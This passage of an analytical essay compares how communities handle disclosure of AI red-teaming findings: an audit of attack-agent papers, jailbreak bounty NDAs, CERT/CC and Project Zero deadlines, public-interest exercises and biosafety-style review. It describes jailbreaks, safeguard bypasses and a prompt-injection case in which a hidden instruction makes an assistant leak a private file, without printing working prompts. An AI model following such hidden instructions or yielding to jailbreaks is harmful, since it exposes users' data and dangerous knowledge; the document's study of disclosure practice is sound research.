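Saebo and colleagues released their benchmark and code under terms that restrict use to lawful, authorised safety research and warn against unauthorised testing. They drew the tasks from existing public collections, so someone who ignored the terms would gain less than from a set of new flaws. They accept that a malicious user could still practise on the tasks or use them to study how models' safeguards behave. Partnership on AI likewise says that such terms may not deter people willing to break them but can limit uses the researcher didn't intend.

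*Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes how the bounty programme 0DIN divides its public reports into two tiers. Most records give the type of flaw, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. A small set also contains the working prompts, the models' replies, variations for industries such as medicine and finance, and signatures for detecting the attack.

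0DIN reviews records before adding them to the fuller tier, but the review doesn't screen readers. The licence lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose if they credit the source. The industry variations help both defenders and attackers, because a filter that recognises only one wording is easy to evade. 0DIN also distributes weekly copies through two other sites, so it can't reliably withdraw a record released too soon.

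### An audit of 54 papers on attack agents

Happe and Cito looked for a wider pattern in what researchers do than four examples can show. Their *Recognition Without Mitigation* audits papers about systems in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks on a target. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve self-contained CTF puzzles.

Happe and Cito found the papers through two searches. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 peer-reviewed papers out of 215 results. Because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, which are posted online without peer review, they also examined 186 papers that cited either of two early works and kept 19 preprints that the first search had missed.

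Happe coded each paper on eleven points, including whether it had an ethics section, recognised dual use, protected the test environment, released code or advised defenders. He discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models also coded the papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. Happe and Cito had written one of the two early works themselves, so they were not outside judges.

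Researchers recognised in 31 papers (57%) that others could misuse their work, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only eight (15%). A countermeasure counted if the researchers had told a company about a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricted access for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In 49 papers (91%), they described protections for the experiment, such as an isolated test environment, but someone who downloads the agent can run it without them. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of these researchers reported the bypass to the model's provider.

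The 15% figure excludes general advice, which Happe and Cito did not count as a concrete countermeasure, although they acknowledge that general precautions would help against the well-known attacks most of the agents used. Including general advice raises the share to 33%. They also give a far more generous estimate of 70%, which assumes that every unreleased agent was withheld as a precaution.

Half the papers released source code or prompts:

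| | Released (27 papers) | Did not release (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure or general advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

In the first group, 21 papers came with public source code, and six printed only the prompts. Happe and Cito label the second group "withheld", but only four of those papers cited security reasons or offered gated access. The other 23 gave no information about availability. Their researchers may have been cautious, wanted to sell the software, or not tidied it up for release.

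The difference between 70% and 44% does not show that thinking about misuse makes researchers more willing to release their work, or that releasing it makes them think harder about misuse. Happe and Cito report no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if releasing work and thinking about misuse were unrelated.

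The mix of preprints and peer-reviewed papers could also explain part of the gap. Preprints released code or prompts more often than peer-reviewed papers (68% versus 40%) and discussed ethical questions about one and a half times as often, although neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the two groups can create a link between releasing materials and discussing ethical questions even if neither affects the other. Researchers who publish an attack tool may also feel more need to justify themselves in print.

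### What institutions ask of researchers

Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. All six may reject papers that don't comply, but their requirements vary widely. USENIX Security has the fullest rules. Authors there must include a titled ethics section, identify the people affected, weigh harms against benefits and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe their mitigations or list the risks that remain. IEEE S&P requires the titled section but makes most other items conditional. NDSS requires authors to consider the harm that publication itself could cause. AsiaCCS offers a sentence or two of guidance. None requires every paper to discuss misuse, though four expect coordinated disclosure when researchers find a vulnerability.

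Most of the 54 papers predate these rules and so did not break them, but they show how much practice would have to change to comply. Only 37% had a titled ethics section, and only 7% both weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision.

The USENIX Security conference expects authors to share their code and data by default and to explain anything they withhold. In both the open science and ethics sections of their paper, Heldt and colleagues give the unfinished disclosures as a reason for withholding material. The conference's policy therefore allows exceptions. Partnership on AI warns that under a stricter rule, a conference could reject a paper because the researchers thought it irresponsible to publish their data.

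NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards, such as usage terms, restricted access or filters, for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They can answer "no" or "not applicable" with a justification. The question applies to releases like the attacking model in ADVERSA, but less clearly to an agent made of ordinary code around someone else's model.

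Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations for three groups, so that the decision does not rest with researchers alone. In outline, they are:

- **Researchers** should disclose more about the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and make discussion of those consequences normal.
- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and commend researchers who identify harmful ones.
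- **Conferences and journals** should include such consequences in peer review, and set up a separate process for assessing papers by risk.

Early review is probably the most useful of these for attack research. By the time a paper is ready, a team may already have promised its funder to publish everything, a problem Partnership on AI also describes. A conference reviewer who objects at that stage can only reject the paper or ask the team to break its promise.

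### Does an ethics statement change conduct?

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it, because researchers can satisfy most of these rules by writing about harm. Some of their data support this. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 48% reported no countermeasure, not even general advice.

Papers that recognised dual use offered at least general advice much more often than other papers (52% against 9%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The audit found only eight such cases in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It therefore remains unknown whether recognising dual use leads to stronger precautions.

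The audit also can't show what effect a compulsory ethics statement has, because most of the researchers weren't required to write one. A better test would compare what researchers released before and after a conference introduced the requirement, using a similar conference that didn't change its rules as a control. The people running the test would need to examine the released files and any access controls, because the requirement will increase the number of ethics statements whether or not researchers change their conduct.

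Happe and Cito want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm the researchers accept. These questions are harder to answer with general remarks, and reviewers can check some of the answers, for example by trying to download an agent that a team says it has restricted access to. Happe and Cito also want researchers to consider how better models might change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that future models could make the agent more open to abuse.

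### Weighing secrecy against reproducibility

When researchers withhold material, outsiders find it harder to catch their mistakes. In Heldt and colleagues' study, AI agents claimed a complete repair in 12 scored attempts on the nonpublic software, but nine of those repairs were incomplete. This result is a useful warning to anyone who relies on such agents, but other researchers need controlled access to check it because the test inputs and detailed scoring rules are private. Owiredu-Ashley held only one conversation for each combination of goal and target model, so another team would need the exact prompts and many more attempts to learn whether the four successes were typical or lucky.

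Access on request is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to answer the requests. A lone researcher may change jobs or lose the files, and can't easily check a stranger's identity. Partnership on AI says that vetting takes resources and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. It also warns that a company could present a restrictive policy as responsible publication when its real aim is to protect its intellectual property. Researchers could reduce these problems by leaving the material with a university or another trusted body, and publishing the conditions for access and a deadline for replies. If they also published a hash of the files, a later reviewer could confirm that nobody had altered them.

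How much material reviewers need depends on what the researcher claims. A redacted example and a mock target may be enough to show that a kind of attack is possible, but nobody can check a success rate against a named product without the exact inputs. A researcher who will not share those inputs with anyone should claim only that the attack is possible.

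## How do the rules differ between communities, and why?

If the learner who made a commercial assistant leak a private file asked several communities what to do next, she would get conflicting instructions. A software security coordinator would probably give the vendor 45 days and then publish. An AI company might pay her for a jailbreak on condition that she never described it. An organiser of public-interest exercises would ask what the people whose records could leak think of the assistant. A biologist might ask who had reviewed the experiment before she ran it.

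### Software security: publication without the vendor's consent

Software security has mostly settled the dispute between full and coordinated disclosure by setting deadlines. The finder tells the vendor privately, as vendors wanted, but publication doesn't require the vendor's agreement. CERT/CC announced such a rule in October 2000. According to Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, CERT/CC would publish every report within 45 days, even if the vendor had no patch or workaround ready.

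CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit, with exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. In response to the objection that publishing unrepaired flaws helps attackers, CERT/CC says many would become public anyway, because people who find flaws often publish them, sometimes with working attacks, when they see no other way to make a vendor act. It also thinks a shorter limit would achieve little, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

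Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor repairs the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 the team announced a trial in which it also names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This tells customers that a repair is due. Attackers also learn which product to examine, but they don't get a description of the flaw.

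Vendors usually meet the 90-day deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 issues from February 2015 onwards. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, so only 60 (3%) became public without a patch. The figures show that about three months is enough for most ordinary software, but they don't show how many flaws vendors would have fixed without a deadline.

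AI tools that find flaws quickly are now shortening disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently gives owners 90 days when Claude finds a flaw in their software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or as soon as a patch appears. For flaws under active attack, the target is seven days. Thirty days is less than the period CERT/CC considers tough, although Anthropic may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. Anthropic also says it will limit its reports to the number maintainers can handle, and will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

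### One flaw, several vendors

Deadlines are harder to manage when several companies sell the same faulty part. Suppose the learner's vendor had bought the code that fetches files for its assistant from a supplier, and that four other companies had built the same code into their products. CERT/CC calls such companies downstream vendors. With its help, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The learner reports the flaw and asks for help. CERT/CC checks the report and may decline it, for instance because the flaw is minor or the staff have no time.
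2. If CERT/CC accepts, it contacts the supplier and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt to make contact. The learner can negotiate a different date.
3. CERT/CC helps the supplier develop and test a patch, and helps it warn the downstream vendors. If the supplier doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn them itself.
4. If possible, the downstream vendors receive the patch privately so that they can prepare their own updates.
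5. The supplier or CERT/CC assigns a CVE identifier. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft advisory to the learner and the vendors for comment.
6. On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes its advisory, which explains the flaw and how to install the patch or reduce the danger. The vendors and the learner can publish their own accounts.

A vendor that disputes CERT/CC's assessment can have its statement included in the advisory. The learner can't overrule CERT/CC's decisions about its advisory, but she owns her finding and may publish it whenever she likes.

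Each extra participant makes the embargo harder to keep. CERT/CC gives early notice to anyone it trusts who can help with a fix, often including vendors whose products turn out to be safe, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists incompatible disclosure policies and premature publicity as problems that arise. If one downstream vendor released its patch a week early, attackers could study the change and use what they learned against products that were still unpatched.

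Communication is also slow if the coordinator has to relay every message. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, its VINCE platform, which CISA has since replaced, let the vendors in a case talk to one another directly.

This process suits only half of the learner's finding. The vendor can probably fix the file permissions within 45 days, and an advisory can prompt customers to check that they have the update. The other half, the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, is more like the cases where CERT/CC extends its schedule, but nobody can estimate how long the extension should be.

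### AI companies: bounties and confidentiality agreements

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers outsiders up to $35,000 for reporting a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers have to apply, and those Anthropic accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They then receive the questions and free access to a version of the model with its current safeguards. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide how much to pay.

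Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may store, share or publish what they submit indefinitely. The programme also invites reports of jailbreaks that are already public, so on a literal reading participants could need permission to discuss those too.

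Part of this secrecy is justified. A published question set would tell attackers what to ask, and developers could train models to refuse those questions without making them any safer on others. These reasons don't apply to a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's bounty for biological and similar dangers had comparable terms in August 2026, with an NDA that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company's agreement clearly allowed a researcher to warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

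Anthropic's ordinary security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 terms give an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the paid programmes has nowhere safe to report. The terms promise legal protection for research that follows the security policy, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, since the policy puts them out of scope.

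For ordinary security flaws, the same terms support researchers' right to publish and let them report similar flaws to other companies. They also ask researchers not to discuss a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it, so it can delay publication indefinitely. It doesn't let software owners do the same when Claude finds flaws in their software.

The exception is Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, announced alongside its draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, report it to other affected vendors, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

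They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not because the risks differ. The US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle the next one. The timing supports this explanation, but the two fields also differ in how much publication helps defenders. Anthropic argues that publishing software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders learn what to repair. A detailed answer about making a pathogen gives the public nothing similar to fix. This could explain why Anthropic keeps the biological questions and answers secret, but not why its ban includes jailbreaks it has already fixed.

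The learner's finding fits none of these programmes well, even if the assistant runs on Claude. It isn't a biological jailbreak, and the hidden instruction doesn't unlock any hacking ability. The security bounty covers Anthropic's own code and infrastructure, but the faulty file permissions are in the vendor's system. She could email Anthropic about the model following the hidden instruction in the document, but only the vendor can stop the leak quickly.

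### The case for narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have copied a recent and inferior version of software security's rules. People who found flaws used to accept an embargo of a few months and could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. NDAs have since spread through software bounties and weakened that arrangement. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

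They would keep NDAs, which could still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their work in outline after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Programmes would run all year and accept many kinds of dangerous jailbreak, instead of opening for a month or two to test a single product.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who dislike the terms may publish their findings on social media, sell them or stop looking. Their evidence that capable people are already opting out is thin and consists mainly of online comments about an OpenAI bounty. The NDAs make better evidence hard to collect because participants can't say what they found or how the company responded.

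Google rejects the idea that jailbreaks need a disclosure programme. It says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

Each side is right about a different problem. Within weeks, Anthropic's improved classifier for Fable 5 stopped the reported technique almost every time, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But the many universal jailbreaks that one of the two found support Google's view that the general weakness persists. Google's argument justifies allowing more time for a fix or withholding the details for longer, but it doesn't justify having no proper place to send a report.

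Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two Google reporting tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other was a form for unlawful content, where Google warned that it might take no action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one case, and the company may have acted without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

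In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. Besides grading the findings, it would:

- accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked;
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo;
- help companies share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers;
- help finders publish with credit after the embargo, and pay them from a fund to which the companies contributed.

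Someone who finds a weakness now has to approach each company separately. If they could submit one report to all of them, no single company could suppress it. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which members share information about such weaknesses, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. FLARE-AI handles part of the work of delivering reports.

Companies may find simultaneous notice to governments the hardest part to accept. After the Fable 5 restriction, a developer could fear that any serious report would lead to its product being taken offline before the developer had checked the claim. Without agreed rules about which officials the clearinghouse told and what it told them, companies would have a strong reason not to join.

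The clearinghouse might also have less leverage than CERT/CC, which can publish a usable advisory without the vendor's consent. If a jailbreak had no fix, it couldn't responsibly threaten to publish the technique. It could instead follow Project Zero's newer practice and announce which company had received a report, for which model, and when. That would put some pressure on the company without giving attackers the prompt.

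### Public-interest red-teaming: who takes part, and who hears the results?

Public-interest groups object that the people who live with AI systems rarely help decide what counts as a failure. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance conducted 26 interviews and observed three public exercises for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests a test protects and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

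Singh and colleagues mainly criticize public exercises for letting people test only systems that companies have already built. In the learner's case, some employees might object to their employer connecting grievance files to an AI assistant at all. Fixing the permissions wouldn't address that objection, and a flaw report has no place to record it. Singh and colleagues want people's everyday experience of harm to influence systems during development, though they also value public exercises as education.

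Participants' welfare gets more attention here than in most security rules, which mainly protect systems from participants. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that repeated contact with harmful content and the habit of thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025), a UNESCO guide for organisations that want to run their own exercises, tells organisers to provide mental health resources when the material could be distressing, but gives little detail about what to provide. Organisers could also tell participants that they may skip a task or leave without giving a reason.

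The guide also calls for participants from different economic, social and cultural backgrounds, because the people affected by a technology often recognise its harms best. UNESCO's own exercise did not meet this standard, because its participants were senior diplomats and UNESCO staff.

Large public exercises have recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public part of NIST's ARIA pilot, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over and enrolled 457 people. For a second exercise, at a security conference, the organisers chose participants from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say this still produced a varied group, but they give no breakdown. Selecting by score favours people who are good at breaking systems, and they may not be the people a failure would hurt.

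Singapore's exercise in late 2024 looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. This filled a gap, because most red-teaming tests models in English, and a security team that spoke only English could easily miss an insult in Tamil.

Evidence is harder to define in these exercises than in software security. In one of the UNESCO guide's examples, a user asks a model to assess two mathematics students with the same record, a woman named Chineme and a man named David. In the model's answer, David could "excel further", but Chineme's progress depends on opportunities to build confidence. This may be gender bias, as the guide suggests, but the names also suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and the model might have worded its answers differently on another run. The guide warns against drawing conclusions from one biased answer. A better test would repeat the comparison many times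 with several names for each gender, much as the learner repeated hers with and without the hidden instruction.

Chowdhury and colleagues advise organisers to report the results to the model's owner and check after six months or a year whether the owner has acted on them. They also suggest involving participants in writing the report and publicising it widely. They set no embargo, which is reasonable for a finding about stereotypes because criminals gain little from it. That reasoning doesn't apply to their second example, about generating abuse of a journalist, because the guide prints a complete prompt that a harasser could use directly.

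Anonymity complicates returning results. For UNESCO's exercise, the organisation Humane Intelligence kept both the participants and the tested model anonymous. This protects participants who describe harassment they have suffered. Keeping the model anonymous may also encourage companies to cooperate, but readers can't tell which product has the problem or check whether its owner did anything about it.

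Kennedy and colleagues report that the Singapore results helped to build new tests, which the government is developing further, but they don't report whether any company changed a model. Humane Intelligence ran the exercises they describe, and people from the organisation wrote the UNESCO guide, so most of this evidence comes from the organisers.

Under these rules, the learner would send her results to the vendor, its customers and their employees. She couldn't safely tell the customers and employees until the vendor had fixed the permissions, because an employee might try the attack on a colleague's file. After the fix, they would have a good claim to know that their records had been at risk.

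### Life sciences: review before publication

Some biological research could help someone make a weapon, even if its purpose is to prevent disease. Life scientists call this dual-use research of concern and use oversight to manage the risk before results are public. Happe and colleagues consider applying the same approach to attack tools. Before a new model was published, a review board would judge whether it could spread dangerous abilities. The most dangerous systems would need containment comparable to biosafety levels, the graded precautions for laboratories. For example, if a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers would test it only in isolation and wouldn't publish it.

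Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, applies the comparison to test results. She cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's view that unrestricted sharing of hazardous information is a "tragedy of the commons", in which individual decisions to share create a risk for everyone. She suggests that AI companies report red-team results and their fixes to a central body, which would help decide what the public should see.

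The main objection to copying biology's rules is that misuse costs much more in biology. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while a downloaded attack tool costs very little to run and copy. A published agent may also leave a would-be attacker with almost no work to do, whereas a published laboratory method still leaves most of it.

This difference can be used to argue for stricter review, because it makes a careless release of software more dangerous. It can also be used to argue against stricter review, because it makes review easier to avoid. Someone with a laptop can write an attack tool and post it without a laboratory, a funder or an employer. A university board could stop the learner from publishing, but it couldn't stop someone outside the university with the same idea.

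In 2013, governments tried to control attack software before it spread by adding intrusion software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Researchers and companies complained that this would obstruct routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. According to Happe and colleagues, the US declined to implement the rule as written, and its scope was later narrowed to allow harmless security work. The episode suggests that requiring permission in advance can burden defenders heavily, since they are the most likely to ask for it.

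Anyone can copy, for free, a jailbreak prompt that extracts information about biological weapons, but acting on the answer may still require equipment, materials and skill. The comparison with biology therefore fits these jailbreaks better than it fits a hacking agent, though it weakens if models can supply some of the missing skill.

A review board would probably have approved the learner's test quickly, because she used invented records in her own workspace. It might have told her in advance to keep the hidden instruction out of any class material. But if the board met only once a month, customers' files would have stayed exposed while she waited to confirm the flaw.

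### The communities compared

Competitions avoid many of these problems because the organisers supply the targets and can release most information when the event ends. Machine-learning researchers mostly decide what to publish, subject to the terms of use for the models they test and their conference's rules.

| Community | Who authorises the work? | What counts as evidence? | What is published? | When? | Who is protected? |
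|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | The system's owner; a finder may need no permission to test her own copy | A failure that the vendor or coordinator can confirm | An advisory, with a patch or workaround if one exists | After 45 days (CERT/CC) or 90 (Project Zero), with exceptions | Users of the product |
| AI companies, confidential bounties | The company, after an application and an NDA | Harmful answers that meet the company's rubric | Nothing by the finder without consent | No fixed date | Possible victims of misuse, and the company's reputation |
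| Anthropic's open cyber programme | Anthropic; anyone may submit | A cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 | The finder's account | When the finder and Anthropic have agreed the timing | Possible victims, including users of other vendors' models |
| Public-interest red-teaming | The organiser, often with the model's owner | Conversations that participants flag and reviewers check | A report, sometimes without the model's name | After the exercise, with a later check on the owner | Participants and the groups a model may harm |
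| Life sciences | An institution or other oversight body | A case that the benefits justify the risk | What the reviewers consider safe | After review | The general public |
| Competitions | The organiser | A flag, working repair or written account | Methods, and sometimes solutions | Mostly after the event | Contestants, hosts and bystanders |
| Machine-learning research | The researcher, within the model's terms | Success rates and records | A paper, often with code or prompts | When the researcher chooses, unless an embargo applies | Mainly people involved in the experiment |

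Some entries describe the rules' aims rather than actual practice. For example, Happe and Cito audited papers on attack agents and found that few reported a concrete countermeasure, so people outside the experiment often had little protection.

### Why the answers differ

Timing depends mostly on whether the problem can be fixed. A software vendor can avoid embarrassment by fixing a flaw before the deadline, so it has a reason to work quickly. A company that can't remove a stereotype from its model within 45 days can't avoid embarrassment this way, which may be why UNESCO's guide recommends checking progress after six months or a year. In biology, nobody can take back a dangerous method once people have read it, so it is more useful to decide what to release before publication.

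Ownership lets a company treat flaws in other people's products differently from flaws in its own. Google's researchers set disclosure deadlines for flaws in other vendors' software, while Google offers outsiders no disclosure programme for jailbreaks of its models. Anthropic will soon give other developers 30 or 45 days for most flaws, and about a week for those under active attack, yet it can keep a biological jailbreak of its own models confidential indefinitely. The contrast arises partly because jailbreaks have no complete fix, and partly because the company controls access to its models. A researcher can examine a downloaded program without the vendor's help, but she needs an account to test a hosted model, and the company can attach conditions to that account.

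What to publish should depend on what the people at risk could do with the information. Customers who read a software advisory can install a patch or turn off a feature. Knowing the wording of a jailbreak would not protect people who might die in a biological attack, but voters and officials could act on the number of serious jailbreaks and the time companies took to fix them. The experience of people who face discrimination is itself part of the evidence, so an exercise that kept its results from them would lose the witnesses needed for the next exercise.

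Rewards influence which rules finders will accept. CERT/CC credits finders in its advisories unless they ask it not to. Anthropic's biological programme offers up to $35,000 and restricts publication, while its cyber programme offers no money but lets finders publish. An academic who needs a paper may prefer the cyber programme, and a professional bounty hunter may prefer the biological one. Each programme will miss some capable people. A company that wanted both groups could pay finders and still let them publish an outline later.

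Liability gives companies a reason to keep few records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of negligence claims leads some developers to ignore jailbreak reports. As evidence that liability worries the industry, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The testimony shows that at least one company cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report may not be legally safer anyway, since the finder has a copy and an automated reply can show that the company received it.
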